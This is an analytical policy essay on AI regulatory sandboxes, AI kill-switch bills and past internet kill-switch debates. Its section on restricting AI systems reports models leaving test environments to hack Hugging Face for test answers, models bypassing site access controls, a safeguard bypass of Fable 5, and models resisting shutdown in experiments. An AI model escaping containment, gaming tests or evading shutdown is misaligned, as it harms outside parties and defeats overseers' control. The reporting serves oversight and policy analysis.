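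Most governments would probably have missed the old deadline. Marcelin cites a count from August 2025 in which only Spain had a sandbox running, five countries were setting one up, and 16 had not announced any plans. The Commission also had to give them common rules on entry, supervision and exit. It published a draft in December 2025 but had not adopted it by April 2026.

Suppose a small company has written a program that ranks job applicants and wants to test it with a real employer. The articles in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the amended Act, would apply roughly as follows.

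The authority has three months to answer a company's application. Small companies get priority and normally pay nothing, while larger ones might have to cover costs under the draft rules described in Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission closes consultation on draft Implementing Regulation*. The company and the authority then agree on a sandbox plan, which sets out the aims, methods, conditions and timetable.

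During the test, the authority gives guidance and looks for risks. If the program ranks women lower than equally qualified men, the company has to fix the problem. If no effective fix is possible, the authority can suspend the test or end the company's participation.

The authority cannot fine the company for breaking the AI Act as long as the company keeps to the plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith. The protection covers other laws, such as data protection law, only if the authorities responsible for those laws were actively involved in the supervision and gave guidance on compliance. A rejected applicant can still sue the company for damage under ordinary liability law.

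When the test ends, the authority writes an exit report on what the company did and what it learned. Officials and assessors must take the report "positively into account" and use it to speed up their checks to a reasonable extent. The report does not replace those checks, and the program must still meet the Act's requirements before the company can sell it.

The relief from fines adds little for companies that test only before a product goes on sale, because the Act already exempts most of that testing. A company that tests its program on old CVs in its own office, for example, hardly needs the protection. The exemption doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions, so protection from fines probably matters most there. For many companies, the main benefit of a European sandbox will be free advice on how to comply.

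Article 59 comes closer to a true relaxation. It lets a company reuse personal data lawfully collected for another purpose if it needs the data to develop a system in the public interest, for example to detect disease. The company must keep the data in a "functionally separate, isolated and protected" environment, admit only authorised people and delete the data afterwards. It may not use the data for decisions about the people concerned. This amounts to a technical sandbox inside a regulatory one, and it fits the image better than any other part of the scheme. But isolation and restricted access are ordinary data protection measures, so the drafters might well have required them even if the scheme had been called something else.

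People may have less protection when companies test AI systems on them inside a sandbox than outside one. For real-world tests outside a sandbox, Articles 60 and 61 generally require informed consent, let people withdraw without giving a reason, and limit the test to six months, which can be extended once by up to six more. For tests inside a sandbox, Article 58 requires the authority and the company to agree on "appropriate safeguards" but does not specify consent. An authority could insist on the same rights, and many probably will, but test subjects such as job applicants have no guarantee of them.

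Timing is another weakness. A company that applied to a sandbox on its opening day, 2 August 2027, might wait until early November for an answer. It would then have a month to test before the postponed high-risk duties start in December.

### Waivers under the SANDBOX Act

US Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, introduced the *SANDBOX Act* (2025) that September. Its full title, "Strengthening Artificial intelligence Normalization and Diffusion By Oversight and eXperimentation", was worded to spell out the metaphor. Under the bill, a company could ask the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy for a waiver from federal rules that hinder an AI product. The waivers would cover agencies' rules and guidance, including rules that Congress ordered an agency to make, but not the statutes themselves.

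The director of the White House office would forward each application to the agency that enforces the rule. The agency would have 90 days, or 120 with an extension, to weigh the benefits against the risks of harm to health and safety, economic damage, and unfair or deceptive trade practices. If the agency missed the deadline, the director would presume it had no objection. If the agency refused, the company could appeal to the director, who could overrule the agency.

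The director could also apply for a waiver without a company's request, and any company could then ask to use it. If an agency rejected that application, the director would apparently also decide the appeal. The FCA's scheme has no such conflict, where the regulator that knows the rules also decides who may test under them.

A waiver would last two years, and the director could renew it four times, for a total of ten years. The director would have to grant each renewal unless circumstances had materially changed or the company had broken its agreement and not corrected the violation. Ten years is twenty times as long as an FCA test, and long enough for most AI products to become obsolete.

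The bill includes safeguards. A company would have to report harmful incidents within 72 hours, warn consumers publicly that the product might not work as intended, and submit periodic reports on risks and benefits. Consumers would keep any existing right to sue for actual damages. But that right might be less useful to a consumer whose case depended on the breach of a federal rule, because the company might no longer have to follow that rule.

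The bill would make it hard to stop a test quickly. The director could revoke a waiver only if the company broke its written agreement, and would first have to give the company 30 days to correct the violation. The bill includes no ground for revoking a waiver when a product hurts people but the company has kept to every term, so the agreement would have to provide one.

The list of risks also omits discrimination. The bill defines economic damage as "tangible, physical harm" to a consumer's property or assets. A lending program that turned down more black applicants than white ones would cause no such harm, and it might not deceive anyone. An agency could still try to treat the discrimination as an unfair practice.

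Cruz describes the scheme as "a defined space bounded by guardrails for safety and accountability", as quoted in IAPP's *US senator aims to advance US AI leadership*. Lawfare describes it less favorably, as a way for companies to operate temporarily, "and perhaps permanently", without complying with certain federal regulations. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, joined a letter against the bill. Its summary, *Letter opposing S.2750 (Cruz)*, singles out the length of the waivers.

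PolicySoup's *S. 2750 (119th) Bill Overview* lists the bill as still in committee, where it has been since its introduction. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both houses pass it first.

### Utah's laboratory and the Texas sandbox

Utah already has a scheme much like the one Cruz proposes, but its law doesn't use the word "sandbox". The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Policy Act* (2024) creates a "learning laboratory" under a state Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. The office can sign a "regulatory mitigation agreement" that lets a company use an AI system despite a law that might otherwise prevent it, reduces the company's fines, or gives it time to correct a violation before any penalty. The agreement must also set out safeguards and limits on the system's use, such as a cap on the number of users.

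The Utah Legislature's *Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy Amendments* (2026), in force since May, added "joint interpretation agreements", which clarify how a law applies to a system without waiving that law. The amendments also added regular audits and a second one-year extension, so an agreement can now last three years. But they removed the office's duty to work with participants on benchmarks and assess the outcomes of participation. The office still has to report outcomes to legislators every year, but these may be hard to judge without agreed benchmarks.

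The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect in January 2026, set up a state sandbox. The state's technology department runs it, and any agency whose rules are involved must also approve a test. A company may test a system for up to 36 months without certain state licences, and neither the attorney general nor a state agency may punish it for violating a law the state has waived. The state can't waive the act's own prohibitions, such as its ban on AI systems intended to encourage self-harm or crime.

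| | EU AI Act | SANDBOX Act | Utah | Texas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name in the legal text | "AI regulatory sandbox" | "Regulatory sandbox program" | "Learning laboratory" | "Regulatory sandbox program" |
| What a company gets | Guidance, and no AI Act fines while it follows the plan | A waiver or change of federal agency rules | A waiver, lower fines, time to correct violations, or an agreed reading of the law | Testing without certain licences, and no punishment under waived laws |
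| Who decides | A national authority, or the AI Office for its own sandbox | The agency, then the White House science office on appeal | The state AI office with the agency concerned | The state technology department with the agency concerned |
| Longest period | Not fixed | 10 years | 3 years | 3 years, unless the state extends it |
| How officials can end it early | By suspending the test if no effective mitigation is possible | By revoking the waiver, if the company breaks the agreement and does not correct this in 30 days | At any time, for any reason | By removing a system that poses an undue risk to the public |
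| What still applies | The Act's requirements and liability for damage | Statutes, other rules and consumers' rights to actual damages | Every law that the agreement does not waive or modify | The act's own bans and every law the state has not waived |
| Status | In force, with sandboxes due by August 2027 | In committee | In force since 2024 | In force since 2026 |

These four schemes are about the closest AI law comes to a test of whether a metaphor determines duties. The EU and Cruz both use the word "sandbox", but a European sandbox mainly helps a company comply with a law, while Cruz's would excuse it from complying. Utah and Texas have much the same scheme under different names. If the image of a sandbox had controlled the drafting, the schemes that share a name should have been more alike than the ones that don't.

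Utah's "laboratory" has a "learning agenda", a list of topics for the office to study, which suits the name. But regulatory learning is also an official aim of the AI Act's sandboxes, so drafters evidently didn't need the laboratory image to think of it.

The word "sandbox" may have helped the SANDBOX Act's reputation more than it shaped the bill's contents. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Unveils AI Policy Framework to Strengthen American AI Leadership* cites Utah's earlier sandboxes for legal services and for all industries, and financial technology sandboxes in more than fifty countries. Because these schemes share a name, Cruz can present a ten-year waiver as the next step in a tested tradition. The comparison is partly fair, since many of those schemes do relax rules, but it would be harder to make if the bill were called a waiver programme.

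### Studies of investment

The best evidence on regulatory sandboxes comes from British financial technology ("fintech") firms. Cornelli and colleagues collected data on the capital these firms raised from the start of 2014 to mid-2019. Firms entered the FCA's sandbox in batches, so the researchers could compare those already admitted with those that would enter later. In the two years after entry, firms raised 14 to 15 per cent more capital, or about $700,000. A comparison with similar firms that never entered gave almost the same figure, 15.1 per cent.

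The FCA does not choose firms at random and may pick those that were about to do well anyway. Cornelli and colleagues found no difference in fundraising trends before entry and no link between a firm's entry date and its observable characteristics, which makes this explanation less likely but does not rule it out. In the journal version, *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (2024), they also report that the probability of raising capital rose by 50 per cent and that participants were more likely to survive and to patent inventions.

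Hellmann and colleagues reached a less positive conclusion about the same scheme. They matched each participant with one start-up of the same age and industry and followed both for up to three years before and after the participant entered the sandbox. Participants did better than the matched firms, but no better after the sandbox than before it. This suggests that the FCA selected stronger firms rather than making them stronger.

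Differences in sample size and timing may partly explain the disagreement. Hellmann and colleagues had only 38 participants with usable fundraising data, so they could have missed a moderate effect. Cornelli and colleagues found that the effect was strongest in the first six months and no longer statistically significant a year after entry, and an average over three years could hide a brief rise. A modest, short-lived boost to fundraising is consistent with both studies.

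Hellmann and colleagues did find benefits for other firms. After a start-up entered the sandbox, more new companies appeared in its industry and existing ones raised more money. They suggest that competitors learn from the solutions participants work out with the FCA, such as an online quiz that lets investors certify themselves. The finding is promising, but participants came from just 5 per cent of industries, which contained about half of the high-growth start-ups in the data. Entrepreneurs may simply have been applying to the sandbox and founding companies in the same booming fields.

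None of these results concerns harm to users. Cornelli and colleagues write that it was too early to evaluate the effects on consumers or on financial stability. Investment is a poor measure of benefit to consumers, since a product that overcharges them may still attract plenty of capital. Officials could easily use application and sale dates to measure progress toward the AI Act's aim of getting systems to market faster, but a faster launch is good for users only if the system is safe.

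There is less evidence about AI sandboxes. Marcelin supports the case for them largely with studies of financial technology, and the Spanish sandbox described in the briefing opened in 2025 and involves 12 high-risk systems. Stevens (2026) reports in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* that Utah brought in outside evaluators for the pilots it launched in October 2026. Depending on what they measure, these evaluators might produce some of the first useful evidence about patients.

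Even careful evaluators will struggle to find rare harms in a small test. If an AI system seriously injures one patient in 10,000, a pilot with 1,000 patients has about a 90 per cent chance of recording no such injuries. Evaluators would need about 30,000 patients for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one. Limiting the number of users protects the public during the test, but it makes the absence of recorded injuries weaker evidence that the system is safe.

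### Help for companies and risk for the public

Supporters argue that sandboxes help small companies most, because large ones can already afford lawyers. The British data support this. Fundraising rose more for smaller and younger firms, and firms whose chief executives had a background in financial law gained less, presumably because they needed a case officer less.

Investors also seem to treat admission to a sandbox as a sign of approval, which would explain why they invest so soon after a company enters. That helps a good company, but customers might interpret admission the same way. Utah's law says that participation "does not constitute an endorsement or approval from the state", but a patient who hears that the state has let an AI system renew prescriptions may well assume that the state has endorsed it.

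Utah's agreement with the health company Doctronic shows how the risk can shift. Utah became the first American state to let a chatbot renew prescriptions without a doctor, according to *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* (Constantin, 2026). By July 2026 the state's medical board wanted the pilot halted. The AI office could have ended the agreement at any time, but by October the state had expanded its programme to more companies (Bruce, 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*). The dispute shows that a state can run a medical experiment over the objections of the body with the most relevant expertise, though the board's objection does not prove that the chatbot was dangerous, since doctors also have a professional interest in keeping prescriptions to themselves.

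Supporters of sandboxes usually answer concerns about risk by pointing out that companies remain liable. This deters some carelessness, and Utah also requires participants to have enough money to meet their obligations during testing. Liability works less well when victims don't know anything went wrong. A patient who gets an unsuitable prescription renewal may attribute the symptoms to the illness, and a job applicant rarely finds out why a program gave them a low score.

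Critics also worry about regulatory capture, in which an authority comes to serve the companies it oversees. A case officer who has spent six months helping a company will naturally want it to succeed. The AI Act adds to this risk by requiring authorities to use their discretion "with the objective of supporting innovation". Competition between countries could make this worse. Marcelin warns that providers might choose the least strict sandbox, and the common rules are supposed to give participation the same legal effect throughout the EU.

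The Act relies mainly on publicity to guard against capture. Authorities must publish annual reports, or summaries of them, covering incidents as well as successes. That should help, but the exit report on a company becomes public only if both the company and the authority agree, and a company whose test went badly has little reason to agree.

Few companies take part, which limits what regulators can learn. The FCA accepted about 25 firms at a time, and Utah had signed only three mitigation agreements by January 2026, judging by JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process*. Those agreements covered a mental health app for teenagers, a dental diagnosis tool and Doctronic's prescription renewals. Supporters can fairly answer that a few tests are enough to show where a law is unclear, and that other companies benefit if the regulator publishes what it learned. Spain's AI agency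 did this in December 2025, when it published guidelines on complying with the AI Act that drew on its sandbox.

Utah offers the clearest example of a test feeding into legislation. On 24 November 2026, its AI office posted a draft law on clinical AI, which Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) examines. The draft distinguishes systems that only assist a clinician, systems that act before a clinician has reviewed the case, and systems that treat patients without meaningful review. It would hold the company responsible as a health care provider and expose it to malpractice claims. A scheme for relaxing rules has thus led officials to propose rules that add duties.

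Under the SANDBOX Act, the director would send Congress a yearly list of rules to repeal or amend because companies had operated safely without them. Congress could act on the list through a fast-track vote. The bill provides no similar route for adding a rule that a test had shown to be necessary.

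## What happened when AI systems were restricted in practice

Bills and standards describe how people are supposed to stop an AI system. On at least four occasions since 2023, a regulator, a government department or a company has restricted one. None of them had a law about AI kill switches, so they used their existing powers.

### Italy's block on ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023, ChatGPT suffered a data breach involving users' conversations and subscribers' payment details. Ten days later, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. The headline of AGI's *"Raccolta illecita di dati", dal Garante stop a ChatGPT* (2023) used the word "stop", but the order was a "provisional limitation" of data processing.

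The power came from Article 58 of the EU's general data protection law, which lets an authority limit or ban the processing of personal data. The Garante's president used it alone, as an urgent measure, and the full authority ratified the order on 8 April, as Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023 [9874702]* (2023) records. Besides the breach, Garante Privacy's *provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024) lists as reasons inaccurate information about people and the lack of any age check on a service meant for users over 13.

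The order took effect as soon as OpenAI received it, according to IRIS Merlin, a European source on media law. OpenAI itself then blocked ChatGPT in Italy, while people elsewhere kept using it. In April the Garante offered to suspend the order if OpenAI met a list of conditions by the end of the month. The conditions, listed in Garante Privacy's *ChatGPT*, covered what OpenAI told people about its use of their data, the rights of users and non-users, and its legal basis for processing. OpenAI restored the service on 28 April, about four weeks after the order.

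The Garante's order can be explained without the word "brake", but unlike most proposed AI pauses, it came with a published list of conditions for ending it. It could address only problems that data protection law recognises, so the Garante would have had no grounds to act against a model that was good at designing weapons but handled personal data carefully.

### Export controls on two Anthropic models

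Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while the less restricted Mythos 5 was available only to a few cybersecurity partners. Three days later, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own employees.

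Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled Fable and Mythos for everyone. Its other models kept running. By 12:25 a.m., about seven hours after the letter arrived, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) had reported the shutdown.

The Commerce Department used an "is-informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it needs an export licence. The department sends such letters fairly regularly to firms that sell chips to China, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* notes, but had never issued one this broad for AI models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the department had advised three times between 2009 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export. A bill before Congress would give the department power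 over remote access, which suggests that it may not have had that power in June. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the order exceeded the government's authority.

The government issued its order after Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The order borrowed its approach from export law, which fit the problem poorly. Export law deals with foreigners, so the order did too, although an American could have misused the technique as easily as anyone else.

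On 26 June a second letter let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again. The department lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, and users regained access the next day. By then, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also blocks harmless programming requests more often. It had also promised the government more early access to future models. Anthropic maintains that weaker models could find the same software flaws, so the shutdown may have prevented very little.

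The conditions for lifting Italy's order were public, but the US government did not publish its letter or its reasons. An anonymous legal expert cited in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* thought the episode could discourage AI companies from cooperating voluntarily with government testing.

POLITICO's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) cites a Reuters report that Secretary of State Marco Rubio asked American diplomats in July to push back on talk abroad of a "kill switch" on US technology. In American bills the term refers to a safety measure, but to a foreign government that depends on American models it means Washington's power to take them away.

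### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models, with the safeguards it uses for customers turned off. The models left their isolated test environment, broke into Hugging Face's systems and obtained a limited amount of private data. OpenAI (2026) believes they were looking for the answers to the test.

Hugging Face and OpenAI both acted without an order from any authority. Hugging Face's security team stopped the intrusion on its own systems and disclosed it on 16 July. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to start halting the tests, and its investigators connected them to Hugging Face the next day. OpenAI then restricted access to the main model involved, an internal research prototype, and paused some of its training. Customers' products worked throughout, but OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in late August,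 according to the company's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

OpenAI had little difficulty stopping its tests once it decided to, but being able to switch them off was of little use until the alert came, eight days after the first break-in on 11 July. One team had noticed models reaching the internet without permission in late May, but the people who handled a related problem in early July did not understand what this meant. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have raised an alarm more than a day before the breach.

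One of OpenAI's remedies is a 30-minute rule for the most severe alerts. Staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within that time that the alert is false. Fortune (2026) describes this as an automatic pause, but in OpenAI's own account people still have to act, and fully automatic shutdown is a later goal. The rule is still an improvement, since staff who are uncertain are now expected to pause the activity instead of waiting longer.

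### Internet access in Anthropic's tests

Anthropic had a similar problem on a smaller scale. On 30 July it disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems in three incidents. A test environment built by a partner had connected them to the internet by mistake. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, by the end of August the company had added a program that blocks attempts to escape a test, ends the task and alerts a person.

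Milder cases then led to a broader restriction. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 9 October 2026) reports that Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website and reached data behind a fee or an access control. Some cases involved American government sites. Anthropic considered the impact minimal but cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, as *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reported two days later. It acted voluntarily, though it briefed the White House and notified the agencies concerned. The evaluations could continue offline, customers kept their access to Claude, and no end to the restriction has been reported.

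The UK's AI Security Institute used to deliberately allow internet access in its hacking tests. In nine of 43 test runs, Mythos 5 took actions beyond the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Internet access is no longer standard in those tests.

Cutting the internet connection makes such accidents much less likely. But many customers use Claude to browse the web, and an offline test can't fully show how it will behave there.

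### How well the metaphors fit

| Case | Closest image | Where the image fits badly |
|---|---|---|
| Italy, 2023 | A brake with stated conditions for release | The order restricted the use of personal data in one country and left the model alone |
| Export controls, 2026 | A kill switch | The government asked for a limit on foreigners, and the company turned it into a full shutdown |
| OpenAI, 2026 | A sandbox that failed, then a kill switch | The victim stopped the intrusion on its own systems before OpenAI knew about it |
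| Anthropic, 2026 | A technical sandbox with thicker walls | The walls surround only the tests, and the same models still browse the web for customers |

According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI had both paused or slowed some of their work, but "neither is stopping", and they had settled on the blander term "pacing".

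Four cases are too few to support any general claim about which tools work. The companies also cooperated in all four, which made every restriction easier. OpenAI blocked its own service in Italy, and Anthropic complied within hours with an order it thought was mistaken. Nobody has yet seen what happens when a developer refuses. The cases also don't test what happens when a model resists. In some experiments, models have interfered with attempts to shut them down, so future systems may be harder to stop.

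Most of the details come from the parties involved. OpenAI contributed to Hugging Face's report on the breach, according to Fortune (2026), so the two companies' accounts are not independent, though the research organisations METR and Redwood Research investigated the models' behaviour separately. In the export case, a US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), but the public still relies heavily on Anthropic for information about the letter's contents.

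Even a company that wants to disclose every incident can miss some. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 test transcripts and missed a fourth incident, from January. Staff found it only in August, while gathering records for METR (Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026)). A much wider search found no others as serious.

### Would H.R. 9917 have covered the OpenAI breach?

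The bill before the U.S. House of Representatives excludes red-teaming and other structured testing. TechRepublic's *Congress Moves on AI Kill Switch After OpenAI Security Incident* suggests that the Hugging Face breach may therefore not qualify as an incident under the bill.

There is a good case that the bill's exclusion for testing covers the models' break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI had planned the test, which consisted of 898 set tasks, and the models were still trying to pass it when they broke in. The bill says that red-teaming takes place "in a controlled environment" but doesn't say this about "other structured testing", so Congress could have meant the second phrase to include tests with looser controls. The exclusion also has a sensible purpose, because companies would have a reason to test less if any alarming test result could bring a government order.

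On the other side, Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in the test, and its servers were outside it. Once the models had escaped, the environment was no longer controlled, so their conduct no longer met the bill's definition of red-teaming. Courts often interpret a general phrase in light of the specific term beside it, so they could hold that "other structured testing" must be controlled too. A wish to encourage testing also doesn't justify ignoring harm to outsiders. Representative Ted Lieu, the bill's sponsor, has compared it to car crash testing, where few people would count an injury to a passer-by as a test result if a car left the track.

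The second reading seems better to the extent that the harm fell on outsiders, but OpenAI would have a reasonable argument against it. Rep. Ted Lieu's own remarks don't settle the matter. In an interview reproduced in his office's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), he cites hacks that happened during testing as a reason to pass the bill, yet describes it as applying "after you complete your model". The Secretary of Homeland Security could not easily fix the problem either, because the bill tells the Secretary to update the definitions of covered companies and covered technology, but not the definition of an incident.

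OpenAI could raise two further objections. The first is that the bill's "loss of control" requires an unintended goal. OpenAI says its models were "hyperfocused" on solving the test, so a lawyer could argue that they pursued the intended goal by unintended means. But the bill's examples include a system that alters its safety restrictions without permission, which is close to what happened. The second objection is that OpenAI never offered the main model, a prototype, to customers. That might not be enough, because another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part and copied some of Hugging Face's private data into a public dataset.

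An emergency order would have added little by 19 July, when OpenAI was already stopping its tests. The reporting duty might have mattered more. The unauthorised internet access in May occurred during training, so the bill's exclusion, which mentions only testing, may not have covered it. If it had counted as a loss of control and the team that saw it had recognised it as one, OpenAI would have had to report it to the government by about mid-June, roughly four weeks before the breach. But the model was unreleased then too, so the bill might still not have applied.

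Lieu also cites the restrictions on Anthropic's models as a reason for the bill, but the bill probably would not have authorised them. A report that users can get around a model's safeguards is not one of the four kinds of incident. Fable 5 was also three days old, and the bill's revenue test is based on what "such technology" earned in the previous calendar year. If that phrase means a particular model, no model could qualify in the year of its release. A court might read it more broadly, to cover all of a company's large models. Even then, without an incident, a government that wanted to stop Fable 5 would have had to use export law again.

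## Comparison with internet policy

Most AI measures associated with a control metaphor are still bills or have only just taken effect. Internet policy has a longer record, so we can see what happened to the measures associated with each metaphor.

### Superhighway, web and cyberspace

In the 1990s the leading metaphors described the internet itself. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof, whom Maas quotes in *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors*, explains what three of them imply about regulation. A "World Wide Web" suggests something that grew by itself from many linked points and is presumably beyond regulation. An "information superhighway" stresses speed and commerce, and suggests infrastructure that the nation pays for and the federal government regulates. "Cyberspace" can suggest either a new frontier or another territory where property rules and state control apply.

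"Cyberspace" can support opposite policies, and "superhighway" isn't much more definite. A highway might suggest public funding, but private firms also use highways to move goods for profit. Vice-President Al Gore had been promoting the superhighway for years when, in 1995, the US government retired the publicly funded network at the core of the internet and left its role to commercial carriers.

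Blavin and Cohen (2002), in *Gore, Gibson, and Goldsmith*, trace three metaphors for the internet (the superhighway, cyberspace and "real" space) through court opinions and legal commentary. They warn that lawyers who use a metaphor without reflection may take for granted the "realities" it enables. This warning concerns how people interpret law and is not evidence that a metaphor changed what a legislature wrote.

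### "Cyberspace" and US Cyber Command

The American military has for years treated cyberspace as a "domain" of conflict, like land, sea, air and outer space. Branch (2020), in *What's in a Name?*, calls this a foundational metaphor, one that a label implies without anybody stating it. If cyberspace is a domain, it seems natural for the armed forces to defend it and have a command for it. Branch argues that this language was essential to expanding the military's role in cybersecurity, and that particular interests within the Department of Defense used it to support the creation of US Cyber Command.

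Cyber Command also had other causes. The Defense Department had set up a joint task force to defend its computer networks in 1998, several years before its strategy documents called cyberspace a domain. In 2008 malicious software spread through classified military networks, and the Secretary of Defense ordered the creation of Cyber Command in June 2009. Alarm over the breach and the growth of an existing organisation could have led to a similar command under another name.

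Calling something a domain evidently doesn't guarantee it a military command, though the example of outer space is only a rough test. Space was also a domain, yet the United States abolished its Space Command in 2002 and did not re-establish it until 2019.

Branch seems right that people who wanted Cyber Command found the cyberspace metaphor useful. Branch's claim that the metaphor was "essential" is harder to accept, because that would mean they would have failed without it. Congress was also considering a different arrangement that used the same word. In June 2010, about three weeks after Cyber Command began work, three senators introduced a bill with "cyberspace" in its title that gave a civilian department the job of protecting critical private networks.

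### The cybersecurity bill of 2010

The *Protecting Cyberspace as a National Asset Act of 2010*, a U.S. Senate bill from Joe Lieberman, Susan Collins and Tom Carper, would have let the President declare a "national cyber emergency" for specified critical infrastructure, such as part of the electricity grid or a telecommunications network. Under Section 249, the director of a new centre in the Department of Homeland Security would then have told the owners to carry out their response plans, and could have ordered further emergency measures.

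Owners had to comply immediately. They could propose an alternative, but had to obey the original order until the director approved the alternative. Each measure had to be the "least disruptive means feasible", and it lapsed after 30 days unless the director and the President renewed it. The first version set no limit on the number of renewals.

Section 249 covered "any emergency measure or action", which was broad enough to include telling a company to disconnect its network, though the text mentioned neither a switch nor a shutdown. The critics therefore had some basis for their concern, although they exaggerated the danger.

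The label "kill switch" came from outside the bill and predated it. McCullagh (2010) wrote in *Senators propose granting president emergency Internet power*, published the day the senators announced the bill, that the idea of an internet "kill switch" was not new. *Senate Bill Proposes Office Of Cyberspace Policy* (Dark Reading, 2010) reported that an earlier proposal from Senators Jay Rockefeller and Olympia Snowe would have let the government order certain networks disconnected, although its sponsors later removed that power. By 21 June, bloggers, privacy advocates and technology executives were using the phrase against Lieberman's bill, according to OpenNet Initiative's *Lieberman Dismisses Concerns Over Internet Bill* (2010). Rosenzweig (2012), in *The Internet "Kill Switch" Debate*, could not find out who coined the phrase.

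Rosenzweig, a former Homeland Security official, thought the phrase stood for a reasonable question about what a president should be able to order private companies to do in an emergency. The arguments on either side do not depend on whether anybody can turn off the internet. Opponents argued that a power company doesn't want the grid to crash any more than the president does, and that attacks move too fast for declarations and orders. Supporters replied that the government might know of a coming attack for which companies had not prepared.

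### The sponsors' reply and section 706

The sponsors answered with a Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee fact sheet, *Myth vs. Reality* (2010), which denied that the bill contained a kill switch and pointed to an older law that arguably did. Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 lets the President close "any facility or station for wire communication" or put it under government control during a war or a threat of war. The President does not have to notify Congress first, and the power can last for six months after the threat ends.

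Woodrow Wilson used such powers during the First World War, when he relied on an earlier radio law to put every radio station under the Navy, as David Opderbeck recounts in *Does the Communications Act of 1934 contain a hidden Internet kill switch?* It is less clear whether section 706 applies to the internet. Another of its clauses covers devices "capable of emitting electromagnetic radiations", which describes any computer, but Rosenzweig notes that Congress wrote it about half a century before the internet existed and that a president who relied on it would risk a lawsuit.

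Lieberman offered his own metaphor in his statement to the committee, *S. 3480, The Protecting Cyberspace as a National Asset Act*, saying that the bill would give the President a "scalpel" for individual systems in place of the "sledgehammer" of shutting down whole networks. This described the two laws fairly accurately. But he had already weakened his case on CNN by saying that China could disconnect parts of its internet in wartime and that "we need to have that here too", as quoted in Raw Story's *China has the power to shut down its Internet* (2010).

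The committee then amended the bill to cap the renewals, so that longer emergencies needed congressional approval. The sponsors said the limit was 120 days, although the clause can be read as allowing 150. The amended bill also barred officials from taking control of infrastructure, and let them block communications that merely passed through it only if nothing else would work. Owners could now challenge their place on the list of critical infrastructure.

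These changes don't show that the image of a switch guided the drafting. McCullagh had complained on the first day about indefinite renewal, and anyone wary of emergency powers would have done the same without the metaphor. Lieberman credited committee members, witnesses, civil liberties groups and businesses with suggesting the amendments, as the bargaining account would predict.

### A ban on shutting down the internet

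In February 2011 the sponsors introduced a successor, the Cybersecurity and Internet Freedom Act, which said that neither the President nor any other federal officer or employee had "the authority to shut down the Internet". *Lieberman, Collins, Carper Introduce Bill to Address Serious Cyber Security Threats*, a press release from the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, quotes Lieberman complaining that "kill switch" had become the "death panels" of the cybersecurity debate, a reference to a false claim about President Barack Obama's health care bill. It also quotes him as saying that it is impossible to turn off the internet in the United States.

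A clause that forbids something its sponsor considers impossible has little purpose except to answer the label. It therefore does well on the test of peculiar detail, and it may be better evidence than anything in the AI bills that a control metaphor shaped operative text. In this case, the metaphor led the drafters to prohibit a switch rather than create one.

The sponsors might have added the ban because of Egypt's internet shutdown, even if nobody had ever said "kill switch". In late January 2011, President Hosni Mubarak's government cut off most of the country's internet access during mass protests. The sponsors condemned this on 1 February, according to TV Technology's *Cybersecurity senators say they wouldn't give U.S. president authority to kill Internet*. The advocacy group Free Press (2011) replied the next day that the earlier bill would have created "virtually unchecked" authority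 over key parts of the internet.

The ban was also narrower than it sounded, because an official who could not shut down "the Internet" might still have ordered one company to disconnect one network, which was the more realistic worry. The new bill's provision for judicial review of the list of critical infrastructure probably protected companies more than the ban did, and the metaphor had no obvious influence on that provision.

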